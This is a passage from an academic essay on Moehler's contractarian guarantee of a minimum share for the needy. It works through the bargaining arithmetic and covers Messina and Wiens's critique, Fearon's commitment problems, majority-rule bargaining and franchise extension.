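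These payoffs also conflict with Messina and Wiens's earlier assumption. In their model of the peace game, both parties get more under Moehler's rule than from war, which is why following the rule is an equilibrium. Following it would not be an equilibrium with a division of 40 and 60.

### Counting the shortfall twice

Messina and Wiens make two adjustments for a single shortfall. They give the weaker party 30 units in advance, and then also raise its disagreement payoff from 10 units to 40 for the bargaining over the rest. But a party that already has 30 units needs only 10 more to reach 40. If its disagreement payoff stays at 10 when the parties bargain over the remaining 70 units, the stronger party's share maximises

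(x − 50)(70 − x − 10).

The stronger party then gets 55 units, and the weaker party gets 15 plus the 30 set aside for it, or 45 in total. The parties reach the same result if they set nothing aside and only raise the weaker party's disagreement payoff to 40, because (x − 50)(100 − x − 40) is the same expression. Messina and Wiens get a split of 40 for the stronger party and 60 for the weaker only by making both adjustments.

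At x = 40, both factors in their formula, (x − 50)(30 − x), equal −10, which suggests an error. The product is positive only because it multiplies two losses, whereas the Nash solution considers only agreements that leave each party with at least its disagreement payoff. Messina and Wiens recognize that no such agreement exists under this formula, and they argue that the guarantee leaves too little for cooperation to be rational. But 100 units are enough to give the stronger party its war payoff of 50 and the weaker party the 40 it needs. They seem insufficient only because the calculation subtracts the shortfall twice.

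When the parties count the shortfall once, the guarantee takes 15 of the 20 units the stronger party gains from peace under the Nash solution, so that party still does better than in war. In general, it does at least as well in peace as in war as long as V is at least d₁ + m, its war payoff plus the weaker party's need. The table shows how the two calculations differ as the weaker party's need increases, with war payoffs fixed at 50 and 10.

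| Weaker party's need | Is its Nash share of 30 enough? | Messina and Wiens's calculation | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 55 and 45 | 62.5 and 37.5 |
| 30 | Just enough | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
| 40 | No | 40 and 60 | 55 and 45 |
| 50 | No | 30 and 70 | 50 and 50 |

On the direct calculation, when the weaker party's needs are between 30 and 50 units, it needs the guarantee and the stronger party would rather grant it than fight. The outcome minimum that takes the least from the stronger party has the same upper limit, since a stronger party that expects 50 units from war can let the weaker party have at most 50.

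Moehler's wording favours the direct calculation but does not settle the matter. In the notes to his 2010 article, he refers to a "stabilized starting point" and says that, if the cooperative surplus permits, parties below subsistence must reach their minimum before the standard Nash solution applies. If by the surplus he means the 40 units that peace saves, the weaker party receives 30 of them to reach its threshold and the parties split the other 10, which again gives 55–45. The weak principle of universalization also requires only one adjustment. But Moehler did not object to Messina and Wiens's formula when he replied to them in 2023.

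The correction removes their most striking result but not their whole objection. The stronger party would now rather accept 55 units than fight, but it would still prefer 70. It should accept 55 only if it believes that the weaker party would otherwise go to war, and a weaker party with linear utility would give up 20 units by fighting.

### What the parties want and who is stronger next time

Even on Messina and Wiens's calculation, the stronger party refuses the guarantee only if it does not much mind risk. In the war lottery described earlier, it has a 3 in 4 chance of 60 units and a 1 in 4 chance of 20. If it cares only about having the 40 units it needs, it would accept the 40–60 division to avoid the risk of ending up with 20.

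The agent need not be this single-minded. Suppose that, like the weaker party in the earlier example, it assigns a value of K to reaching the 40 units it needs to survive and a value of 1 to each further unit. War is then worth ¾(K + 20), and a certain 40 units is worth K. The agent prefers the certain 40 if K is greater than 60, that is, if it values survival more than all the other units in dispute. It prefers a certain 55 units to war if it values survival at all.

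Messina and Wiens assume linear utility, which means that agents value every unit equally. The standard theory of rationality does not require this, just as it does not require agents to care about their basic needs. Messina and Wiens's claim that a rational stronger party would refuse the guarantee therefore also rests on an assumption about what people want.

They could use this point against Moehler. With linear utility, the weaker party has no reason to fight over its 30 units. With threshold preferences, the standard Nash solution may already give it 40 units, as shown earlier. This seems a better objection than the one based on their formula. To answer it, Moehler has to defend the extra 5 units that a starting-point minimum would give the weaker party.

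Messina and Wiens also assume that the same party is stronger in every conflict. Moehler's agents expect to be sometimes the stronger party and sometimes the weaker, which could make even the 40–60 division worth accepting. Suppose the party that is stronger today has an even chance of being the weaker one in each later conflict, and that refusing the rule now would mean war in all of them. It loses 10 units today by accepting 40 instead of 50. In each later conflict, it can expect 50 units under the rule but only 30 from war, so a single further conflict could more than make up for the loss. If it expects to be stronger in more than five out of six later conflicts, they cannot make up for the loss.

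This gives the stronger party a reason to prefer Moehler's rule to permanent war. But it gives an agent with linear utility no reason to prefer his rule to the standard Nash solution, because an agent with an even chance of being in either position would average 50 units under both.

### Moehler's reply

In his 2023 reply, Moehler says that Messina and Wiens have misunderstood what contractarians are trying to do. In his view, contractarians add non-moral assumptions about people and their circumstances to rational choice theory. He calls these assumptions the context of choice. One of their main purposes is to narrow the options, often to one, because several acceptable outcomes may not solve a moral problem. His two conditions, about bargaining power and need, belong to this context. He adds that Messina and Wiens's own model supports his conclusion if it includes both conditions.

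Messina and Wiens would not deny this last point, since their aim was to reconstruct a valid argument for Moehler's rule and show what it assumes. Moehler accepts much of their criticism. He agrees that rational choice theory supports different bargaining principles and cannot always single one out. If contractarians had nothing else to work with, he writes, "all bets would be off". Messina and Wiens had complained that he presented the two conditions as requirements of orthodox rationality. He now says clearly that the conditions come from a Hobbesian account of human beings and their circumstances.

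The dispute is therefore about whether prudence supports the conditions. Moehler says that the content of his principle follows "straightforwardly" from them, so the argument depends almost entirely on them. Messina and Wiens suggest that Moehler could defend them by appealing to respect for autonomy or a thin idea of fairness, by showing that contractarians have always assumed something similar, or by producing evidence about how real people behave. Appealing to fairness would mean giving up on persuading people who do not care about it. Moehler relies mainly on Hobbes, and says that his theory does not have to justify Hobbes's assumptions because it starts from them.

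If real people press their advantage in each conflict, as Moehler expects, the stronger party will reject anything worse than war. But as the stronger party, even Hobbes's Foole would accept 52 units if he expected his opponent to follow a 52–48 rule, because the only alternative is 50. He could get more by pressing his advantage if the parties exchanged offers, but Moehler has ruled out further negotiation at this stage.

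Similarly, the condition about need gives the weaker party a reason to reject less than 40 units, but not to reject exactly 40, unless one accepts Moehler's argument from Hobbes's ninth law. Without that argument, the two conditions permit any division from 50–50 to 60–40. The parties would find a unique rule useful, but this does not make any one division in that range the only rational choice.

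Moehler also defends his restriction to unconditional strategies by arguing that agents who sometimes depart from the rule cannot be certain of lasting peace. He includes agents who follow a "grim" strategy, which means keeping the peace until the other side breaks it and fighting in every conflict after that. But two parties who both follow the grim strategy never fight unless one of them makes a mistake. Moehler's agents want as much certainty as possible, so they may well fear a strategy that turns one mistake into a permanent war. That is a reason to prefer a more forgiving response, but it does not rule out every strategy that depends on past behaviour.

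### Starvation and growth

Moehler objects that Messina and Wiens's model leaves out both the gains of a long peace and the possibility that a party falls below its minimum and is permanently eliminated. He says that they in effect assume a moral order that already limits the worst outcomes. The model does omit both, since its parties return after every war to divide the same amount again.

But adding starvation alone could weaken Moehler's case. In the simple example, if the weaker party starves, the stronger party has all 100 units to itself, so it may prefer to let that happen rather than give up 45 units every year. The stronger party loses something only if it benefits from having the weaker party around, or if the weaker party would do serious damage before starving.

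Growth could supply the missing benefit, if it depends on both parties. Suppose the goods increase by 10 units in every year that they live in peace, while their war payoffs stay at 50 and 10. On the direct calculation, the stronger party gets 55 units in the first year, 60 in the second and 65 in the third. If the weaker party had starved at the start, growth would have stopped and the stronger party would have had 100 units every year. The stronger party's total from peace takes 19 years to catch up. A patient party might think this worthwhile, but one that expects its advantage to last could easily disagree. The possibility of starvation should worry an agent more if it might become the weaker party.

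Messina and Wiens anticipated the appeal to growth. They object that Moehler would have to add an assumption about how much growth the stronger party's concessions produce, and that nobody can tell how plausible this assumption is without modeling it. Their most serious objection seems to be that smaller or larger concessions might produce just as much growth. If growth depends on peace, and a 60–40 division keeps the peace as reliably as 55–45, then growth gives the parties a reason to guarantee the weaker one 40 units, but no reason to raise its starting point.

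### Louaas's model of patient agents

Alexis Louaas responded to Messina and Wiens with a different model. As Moehler describes it, Louaas assumes that the agents interact infinitely often and are willing to give up welfare now for more welfare later. Such agents accept limits on their bargaining power because equality and reciprocity help them keep the peace. Moehler thinks the model justifies his principle, or at least a version of it. He also thinks it captures patience better than Messina and Wiens do, and connects this with Hobbes's remark that people want to secure the objects of their desires for the future as well as enjoy them once.

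If the total grows each year, a patient stronger party could accept even Messina and Wiens's demanding version of the guarantee. With the same increase of 10 units a year, their calculation would give the stronger party 40 units in the first year, then 45, 50, 55 and 60. After five years it would have 250 units, the same as it would get from five years at its war payoff of 50, and from then on it would be ahead. By the third year, when there are 120 units to divide, the standard Nash solution would also give the weaker party the 40 units it needs, so in this case the weaker party needs the guarantee only for the first two years.

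The weaker party cannot always wait as the stronger party can, because someone without enough food this year may not live to enjoy next year's growth. Giving up welfare now for welfare later is mainly an option for those who already have enough, which is a good reason to ask the stronger party to wait.

Moehler's support for Louaas is in tension with his criticism of Messina and Wiens for treating the peace game as infinitely repeated. He acknowledges that Louaas also relies on infinite repetition and that real people are not infinitely patient. Patience also tends to increase the number of divisions that a repeated game can sustain, so Louaas needs a further assumption to single out one rule. Moehler says that Louaas's model rests on a distinctively Hobbesian notion of prudence. If so, Louaas too adds to the standard theory of rationality, although he calls his chapter "Justice and Equality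 from Rationality Alone".

### Vanderschraaf and the egalitarian solution

In "Stability Challenges for Moehler's Second-Level Social Contract", the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf questions whether Moehler's second contract would be stable. The article was one of four commentaries in a journal symposium on *Minimal Morality*, according to Virginia Tech's *Book Symposium on Michael Moehler’s Minimal Morality* (2020), and Moehler replied to all four. In 2023 he answered Vanderschraaf again in a single sentence, saying that theorists who make different assumptions about rationality or the bargaining situation will of course reach different principles, and that some of Vanderschraaf's assumptions are morally substantial or even conflict with Moehler's theory.

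This answer supports only the claim that Moehler's principle follows if one accepts his context of choice. Vanderschraaf could say the same about his own principle. To show that his principle is better, Moehler would have to argue that people in a last-resort conflict are more like his agents than like Vanderschraaf's.

Vanderschraaf belongs to a tradition that explains justice as a set of conventions. In *Bargaining Theory* (2023), he discusses how members of a society can settle into bargaining conventions through learning and focal points. This offers a different answer to the problem of selecting an equilibrium. A society could have adopted any of many peaceful divisions, and its history explains why it has the one it does. Moehler accepts something like this for ordinary morality, but he cannot use it in the peace game, where the parties' shared conventions have already failed to settle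 the dispute.

Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian bargaining solution, which gives the parties equal gains in utility over their starting points. To apply it, the parties must be able to compare their utilities, as Moehler noted in 2010. In an abstract quoted in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Strategic Justice and Conventions* (2021), Moehler also objects to its baseline consistency requirement. He argues that this formal feature may limit Vanderschraaf's theory to societies that develop an egalitarian sense of justice, so the theory would not help people who disagree deeply about morality.

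Despite its name, the egalitarian solution may do little for a party in need. If a unit of goods is worth the same to both parties and they start from their war payoffs, equal gains again leave them with 70 and 30. If each unit is worth twice as much to the weaker party, it needs only half as many units for the same gain in utility. It would then receive about 13 of the 40 units that peace saves and end up with about 23, which is less than the Nash solution would give it. If the parties instead start from 50 and 40, the egalitarian solution gives the weaker party 45 units in the first case and about 43 in the second. In this example, a higher starting point therefore helps the weaker party much more than a change of formula would.

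## Unequal power and those who pose no threat

Moehler's agents expect to be the stronger party in some conflicts and the weaker party in others. An agent who was sure of always being stronger would have no use for a guaranteed minimum and would grant one only out of fear. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people are roughly equal in power.

### Rough equality and the veil of uncertainty

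Rough equality can mean that anyone can endanger anyone else. Moehler assumes this when he describes people without a social order as "sufficiently equal by nature to pose a threat to each other". It can also mean that whoever is stronger today may be weaker tomorrow. The first claim can be true when the second is false. A bodyguard could kill the king he protects, but he will probably never be the more powerful of the two.

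The danger gives a stronger party reason to fear its present opponent, but the party also has reason to care about the rule itself, because the two may one day change places and the rule would then protect it. Moehler uses the veil of uncertainty to make this second argument. In *The scope of instrumental morality*, Moehler (2013) explains that people behind this veil know the world they live in, but not which conflicts they will get into or which side they will be on. He takes the idea from Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who used it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) to explain how people who disagree about ordinary laws might still agree on a constitution.

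How much this supports a minimum depends on how often a party expects to be the weaker one. Let q be the fraction of its conflicts in which it is weaker, and suppose that every conflict is like the running example. With linear utility, the party averages 70 − 40q units under the ordinary Nash division and 60 − 20q under the outcome minimum, so it gains from the guarantee only if q is more than ½. The same is true of the starting-point minimum. Two parties who only face each other cannot both be weaker more than half the time, so with linear utility they would never both gain.

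Now suppose, as in earlier examples, that a share below 40 units is worth nothing to the party, reaching 40 is worth K, and each further unit is worth 1. The Nash division is then worth (1 − q)(K + 30) on average, and the outcome minimum is worth (1 − q)(K + 20) + qK. The guarantee is better if

q > 10/(K + 10).

For the starting-point minimum, the condition is q > 15/(K + 20).

| Value of survival, in further units (K) | Outcome minimum beats 70–30 if q is above | Starting-point minimum beats 70–30 if q is above |
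|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 20% | 25% |
| 90 | 10% | 13.6% |
| 190 | 5% | 7.1% |
| 990 | 1% | 1.5% |

A party that gives survival lexical priority wants a guarantee whenever q is above zero. Even a less cautious party should not dismiss a small q, because starvation ends the series. If the party has a 5% chance of being weaker in each conflict, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty conflicts under the 70–30 rule. This assumes that the ordinary rule ignores need. If the parties bargain with these same preferences, the Nash solution may already give the weaker one 40 units, in which case they would not need the guarantee.

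The veil gives much less support to the starting-point minimum. Both it and the outcome minimum secure survival, and moving from the outcome minimum's 60–40 split to 55–45 only shifts 5 units from the stronger party to the weaker. A party with these preferences wants that shift only if it expects to be weaker more than half the time. If extra units mattered less to people who already had many, a somewhat lower chance of being weaker would be enough, but a party that is usually stronger would still have little reason to go beyond the outcome minimum.

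People also differ in how often they can expect to be the weaker party in a conflict. Suppose there are 101 people in a fixed order of strength, each equally likely to come into conflict with any other. The person in the middle is weaker in half of her conflicts, the eleventh strongest in a tenth of them, and the strongest in none. If survival is worth 90 further units to each person, the 90 weakest gain from the outcome minimum and the ten strongest lose. A contract that everyone has to accept would therefore fail if the ten strongest knew their rank.

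### Athens and Melos

In practice, the strong often know that they are the stronger party. In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the small island of Melos submit to its empire. When the Melians refused, the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The Athenians could be confident of staying stronger than the Melians, so uncertainty about the future gave them no reason to offer Melos a minimum share.

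Moehler's theory has an answer to the example of Melos. His agents choose one rule for all the last-resort conflicts they may ever have, so the Athenians would have to be confident of beating every future opponent, and under rough natural equality nobody can be. Eleven years after Melos, the Spartans did destroy the Athenian fleet, and the historian Xenophon reports that people in Athens feared they would suffer what they had done to the Melians.

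But this shows only that Athens's q was above zero, which is enough for an agent who puts survival before everything else but not for most of the agents in the table. Sparing Melos would have made Athens safer only if Sparta's treatment of Athens depended on how Athens had treated others, and it is not clear that it did. The Spartans spared Athens even though it had shown Melos no mercy. Athens might have had a good reason to want everyone to follow a rule of restraint but no selfish reason to follow it alone.

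The answer is more convincing for private individuals in a large society than for a ruling class or an organised majority. Someone who usually wins disputes about land may be in a weak position when she falls ill or needs work, and she can't predict which disputes will matter most. A ruling class or an organised majority may have the advantage in almost every dispute, and may keep it for generations.

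Moehler cannot solve this by hiding more information. If the veil of uncertainty also hid from the Athenians that they have a navy, it would be closer to Rawls's veil of ignorance, and Moehler would have to explain why a selfish party should ignore what it knows.

A party that will always be stronger could still grant a minimum because it fears war. In the war lottery, it has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with only 20 units. The hardest cases for the theory are those in which the weaker party will never become the stronger one and also poses no threat.

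### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist, and can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people, and the creatures could have no property. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac identifies the missing condition for justice as rough equality of power, which Hume had left implicit in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*.

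The creatures have the mental abilities that a contract requires. As Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, they can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. But they neither take part in the conventions that create rights and duties nor benefit from them.

In the running example, a stronger party facing such an opponent would expect to get all 100 units by fighting, because the fight would destroy nothing. Peace would then produce no surplus, so the Nash solution would give the weaker party nothing. Moehler's adjustment would start the parties from 100 and 40, which total more than the 100 units available. The stronger party would have no prudent reason to honor the minimum, even if one argued that it still applies because 100 units are enough to meet both parties' needs.

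In general, when the weaker party needs 40 of the 100 units, the stronger party gains from guaranteeing them only if it expects less than 60 from war. The weaker party must therefore be able to make the stronger party lose more than 40 units by fighting.

A party that poses no threat can still bargain by withholding useful work, but only if it is free to stop working. For example, if the stronger party could produce only 50 units alone, the weaker party could bargain by refusing to help. Hume's creatures do not have this option, because human beings have absolute command over them and could force them to work.

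Infants, some very old people and some people with severe disabilities can neither threaten others nor contribute. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, considers it a common mistake to think that contractarianism must exclude every being that cannot enter into an express agreement. A baby cannot agree to anything, but if its parents would fight for it, other people have as much reason to respect its needs as the parents'. An orphan has no such protection unless somebody else would fight for it.

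### Leaving the powerless to shared morality

In a note to his 2015 reply to McClennen, Moehler assumes a society of rational agents with sufficiently developed mental and physical capacities. He does not address specific duties of distributive justice towards minors, the elderly or people with disabilities.

The prudential reasons for protecting these groups vary in strength. Most adults expect to grow old, and anyone can become disabled through illness or an accident, so behind the veil of uncertainty they have a selfish interest in rules that protect old and disabled people. Adults will not become children again, but they have a reason to stay on good terms with today's children, who will be stronger than they are in a few decades. The argument is weakest for people who are born with severe disabilities and will never gain bargaining power, since nobody choosing the rule can expect to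 be born in that position.

Moehler's theory relies mainly on the first contract, in which people live by the moral rules they share, to protect those who pose no threat. In his 2013 article, he suggests that most members of society may resemble what the philosopher Gerald Gaus calls "rule-following punishers". These people care about moral rules for their own sake and punish those who break them, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off.

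People who punish exploitation on moral grounds could protect someone who has no power at all. Suppose a stronger party could take all 100 units from a helpless person, but its neighbours would then make it lose more than 40 units. If leaving that person 40 units avoids the penalty, the stronger party does better by leaving them. Even a completely selfish party has a reason to respond to this threat, which the victim could not make. But the protection depends on the neighbours' morality, which contractarian arguments are meant to do without.

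It also depends on the members of a society agreeing about whom to protect. If they disagree about what they owe to a severely disabled child, the first contract does not settle the matter. The second may never apply, because it covers only disputes that threaten the peace, and a person who can do no damage could starve without causing one.

Children also join Moehler's second contract late. He proposes that all members of society sign an actual contract with the institutions that enforce the rule. Adults sign at the outset, and children sign when they reach the age of consent. This is a sensible way to obtain consent, but children need food long before they are old enough to sign.

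Moehler's *Minimal Morality* was the subject of journal symposia in 2019 and 2020. In *On Minimal Morality* (2020), John Thrasher raises several challenges to the theory and describes Moehler as perhaps the most full-throated defender of "orthodox instrumentalism", a term Thrasher takes from Gaus. This description fits the second contract well. But if the powerless depend on the first contract, they depend on people who are not simply instrumentalists, and Moehler's argument gives a thorough instrumentalist no reason to become one of them.

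Dominick Cooper (2019), in *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable*, asks whether Moehler's principle can protect the most vulnerable. He considers non-human animals, people who have little bargaining power in a particular conflict, and people who are worse off today because of historical injustice. He also discusses goods that cannot be divided. If two families need the only available house, for example, no division of it can give both a minimum.

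The running example shows why past injustice is a problem. Suppose each party would have expected 30 units from war, but the stronger one's ancestors seized land and weapons from the weaker one's, so the stronger party now expects 50 and the weaker 10. Without the seizure, they would have divided the goods equally, with 50 units each. The ordinary Nash solution now gives the weaker party 30 units, and Moehler's rule gives it 45. His rule therefore reduces the weaker party's loss from 20 units to 5, but it cannot remove the rest, because the parties have to settle these conflicts without relying on their history.

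In *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019), Chad Van Schoelandt accepts Moehler's account for the sake of argument but thinks that minimal morality supports only very limited cooperation, so people have good reason to avoid falling back on it. He proposes levels between minimal morality and a full shared morality. Moehler says that he discusses two levels only for simplicity.

Intermediate levels could greatly help people without power. Two religious groups that disagree about property and government may still both think it wrong to let a child starve. They should be able to keep a rule against that when their other shared rules fail, instead of falling straight back on bargaining power. But this would help only people both groups already want to protect.

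### When a majority can do without the neediest

Two parties need each other to reach an agreement, but in a larger group some members can agree among themselves and leave the rest out. Hobbes observed that the weak can join forces against the strong, but people who already have enough can also join forces against someone in need.

*Bargaining According to the Baron-Ferejohn Model, Taking into Account Need* (Springhorn, 2021) studies how need affects bargaining under majority rule. In the original model, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, players divide a resource over one or more sessions. Springhorn considers three players and at most two sessions. In each session, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect if at least one other player accepts it. If both sessions fail, everyone gets nothing.

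In the version of the model without need, Baron and Ferejohn work backwards from the last session. There, the other players would get nothing by refusing an offer, so the proposer can take everything. Before it begins, each of the three players has a one-third chance of being the proposer and so expects 33⅓ of the 100 units. In the first session, the proposer therefore offers one player 33⅓ units, keeps 66⅔ and gives the third player nothing.

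Springhorn assumes that players die if their share is below their need, so they never agree to less. A player who needs 40 units therefore cannot accept an equal share of 33⅓. When all three players need 40, his solution gives 60 to the proposer, 40 to one other player chosen at random, and nothing to the third. The 100 units could not have met all three players' needs in any case. But when each needs only 30, the proposer gets 70, one other player gets 30, and the third still gets nothing, although 90 units would have met everyone's needs.

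Unequal needs make matters worse for the neediest. Suppose the players need 20, 30 and 40 units, which again add up to 90. Springhorn's solution gives the following divisions, depending on who makes the first proposal.

| Proposer | Player who needs 20 | Player who needs 30 | Player who needs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player who needs 20 | 63⅓ | 36⅔ | 0 |
| Player who needs 30 | 36⅔ | 63⅓ | 0 |
| Player who needs 40 | Just under 30 | 0 | Just over 70 |

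The neediest player survives only if it is chosen as the proposer, which happens one time in three. The least needy player, who needs 20 units, always gets enough. When the neediest player makes the proposal, the other two compete for a place in the majority, and the least needy can win by accepting slightly less than the 30 units its rival needs. More generally, Springhorn finds that any agreement includes the player with the smallest need, if there is only one, and gives that player at least what it needs. That player may still get much less than in the original model, because it has to undercut its rival.

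In two-party bargaining, need can raise the weaker party's share if that party refuses to accept less than 40 units and the stronger party cannot have peace without it. Under majority rule, need has the opposite effect, because the proposer responds to the same refusal by turning to someone who will accept less.

The players might do better to agree on a guarantee before a proposer is chosen at random. If their needs are equal, each has a one-third chance of getting nothing, and a guarantee would remove that risk without changing anyone's average share. The veil of uncertainty works well here because nobody knows who will be left out.

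If the players need 20, 30 and 40 units, they know much more about who would gain from a guarantee. Without one, their average shares are about 43, 33 and 23 units. If they first meet everyone's needs and each can expect a third of the remaining 10 units, the averages become about 23, 33 and 43. The neediest player gains 20 units on average, and the middle player keeps the same average but no longer risks starvation. These two could adopt the guarantee by majority vote. The least needy player would lose 20 units on average and was never at risk of starvation, so it has no selfish reason to agree unless it expects to lose more than 20 units by leaving someone out. In Springhorn's model, it loses nothing by doing so, because a player who is left out cannot fight.

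## Keeping and paying for the guarantee

A 60–40 division leaves both parties in the running example better off than war, the stronger by 10 units and the weaker by 30. They may still fail to agree on it, or one of them may later break the agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war always destroys something they could have shared. His answers apply to any parties who bargain without an outside enforcer.

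### Why parties fight when both would lose

Fearon imagines two players with $100 to divide. They can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that gives each at least $31. In the running example, the corresponding range is from 50–50 to 90–10. The weaker party gets the 40 units it needs only between 50–50 and 60–40, a quarter of that range.

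Fearon proves that such a range always exists under three assumptions: there is some true probability that each side would win, neither side likes gambling, and the parties can divide the goods as finely as they wish. The last two may not hold for a party in need. Fearon compares a leader who seeks risk to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many leaders have been like this. But a party that cannot survive on 30 units has a good reason to gamble. If it cares only about survival, the goods are also indivisible in practice, because 30 units are worth no more to it than none.

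Fearon thinks indivisible goods rarely explain a war, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war, because the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal that both would prefer to fighting. That seems right here, since the parties could draw lots for survival, but the loser could not credibly promise to starve without fighting.

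War can also result from private information. The weaker party knows whether it would fight over a share of 30 units, but the stronger party does not. A desperate party would announce that it will fight, but so would a bluffing one. Fearon proves that in a simple model, where one side makes a single demand and the other accepts it or fights, such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. The weaker party may have to risk starting a war to prove its need.

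His historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. The Tsar refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because he believed Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese government knew its army was better than the Russians thought. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement of this, and if Japan had explained its plans, they would have been less likely to work.

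Commitment problems can cause war even when the parties know everything about each other. Suppose two parties divide 100 units every round and value a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now, so all the rounds together are worth 1,000 units. In a war, each party loses 100 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. One party's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 90%.

If the declining party fights now, it can expect half of 1,000 units minus the 100 it would lose by fighting, or 400. If it waits, a later war will be worth nothing to it, so its rival can take everything. Even if the rival offers all 100 units in the first round, waiting is worth only 100, so the declining party attacks. Both would do better with a permanent division of 55 and 45 units a round, worth 550 and 450 in total, but the rising party would have no reason to keep to it once it was stronger. As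 Fearon points out, the declining party fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

A weaker party that gives up its weapons in return for a guaranteed 40 units runs the same risk. Buchanan's account of renegotiation implies that people judge old terms by what they could get now, and a disarmed party could get very little.

### How much patience the guarantee requires

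Messina and Wiens allow for parties that care less about the future than the present, but this doesn't affect their first comparison of strategies, because each strategy's payoff is the same in every round. Patience matters when the stronger party can gain something now but lose by it later.

Suppose that the stronger party can break the agreement and impose a 70–30 division once, after which there is war for good, worth 50 units a round. Its discount factor, δ, is the present value of a unit that it will receive in the next round. If the agreement gives it s units a round, keeping it is worth s/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 70 + 50δ/(1 − δ). With linear utility, it keeps the agreement if

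δ ≥ (70 − s)/20.

The stronger party therefore keeps to a 60–40 division if its discount factor is at least 0.5, and to a 55–45 division if its discount factor is at least 0.75. The starting-point minimum requires more patience because the stronger party gains more by breaking the agreement (15 units instead of 10) and loses less in each later round of war (5 units instead of 10).

Even a patient party can have a low discount factor if it doubts the relationship will last. Suppose it cares about the future as much as the present but expects a 40% chance in each round that the relationship will end. Its discount factor is then 0.6, so it would keep the 60–40 division and break the 55–45 one. The folk theorem covers only players whose discount factors are high enough, and these figures show how much the required level varies with the terms.

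The stronger party would be more tempted to break the agreement if it could seize all 100 units before the war began. It would then need a discount factor of 0.8 to keep to the 60–40 division and 0.9 to keep to the 55–45 one. Even the ordinary Nash division would require 0.6, so a lack of trust is also a problem for agreements without a guarantee.

Permanent war is an extreme punishment, and a shorter war may be enough to deter a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prospect of two rounds of war deters the stronger party from breaking the 60–40 division, and four rounds deter it from breaking the 55–45 one. But the weaker party has to survive these wars to return to peace. If its chance of getting the 40 units it needs is 1 in 4 each round, it has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving two rounds and a 1 in 256 chance of surviving four. The party that most needs the guarantee would therefore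 have difficulty punishing anyone who breaks it.

Fearon describes a more extreme version of this problem. Each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Repeating the situation doesn't help them cooperate, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and can't retaliate.

Starvation can eliminate the weaker party just as armed force can. If a single round at 30 units kills the weaker party, the stronger one gets 70 units in that round and 100 in every later one. The stronger party would then break the 60–40 division however patient it was, and the more patient it was, the more it would gain. If the weaker party might instead survive and fight permanently, the chance of this must be above 80% to protect the 60–40 division and above 90% to protect the 55–45 one, however patient the stronger party is.

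A reserve would help. If the weaker party already holds enough food for the next few rounds, it can respond to a broken promise before it becomes too weak to do so. But the stronger party has to let the weaker party build up that reserve, and may worry that it will use the food to start a war.

### Sharing power instead of promising transfers

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, apply the commitment problem to whole societies. In the nineteenth century, several European elites gave the vote to people who would predictably tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites who feared revolution could not have prevented it by paying the poor while keeping power, because the poor would not have believed that the payments would continue.

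Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys capital. In most periods it would destroy all of it, so the poor do not revolt. In other periods, which occur with probability q, enough would survive to make a revolution worthwhile. The rich can respond to the threat by paying the poor for as long as it lasts, or by permanently extending the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes. Taxes can only go so high before people move into work that the state cannot tax.

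Suppose that the poor produce 20 of the 100 units in each round, that taxes can bring them at most 30 more, and that a revolution would leave them with 30 units a round for good. Their discount factor is 0.9. If the rich pay only when there is a threat, the poor get 50 units now and can expect an average of 20 + 30q in each later round. This is at least as good for them as revolution if

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (20 + 30q) ≥ 30,

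which means that q must be at least about 26%. If threats are rarer than this, the poor will not settle for payments that stop when the threat does. The rich have to offer them something more lasting, such as a share in power.

This means that the poor may be less likely to gain the right to vote when they are well organised. If they can threaten the rich often, the rich must keep paying, so the poor can rely on the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. The exact boundary between the two cases is less certain. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper, which, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), concerns the proposition that contains this result.

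The case for sharing power is stronger when the poor need more than they produce. The poor in this example produce 20 units, so if they need 40 to survive, they starve in any round in which the rich pay nothing. Even if they can threaten the rich in nine rounds out of ten, they will probably starve within seven rounds, however high their average income is.

History gives the theory some support. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in Britain in 1831, after years of riots, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, and over the next sixty years taxes rose from about 8% to 19% of national product. Competition between parties or a new belief in equality could also explain these reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson reject the explanation based on equality, mainly because Enlightenment ideas had spread through Europe by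 the early nineteenth century, while the reforms came at different times in different countries and usually followed unrest.

They accept, however, that changing values largely explain why British women won the vote, since the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution. The example is awkward for contractarians because a group gained lasting power without frightening those who granted it.

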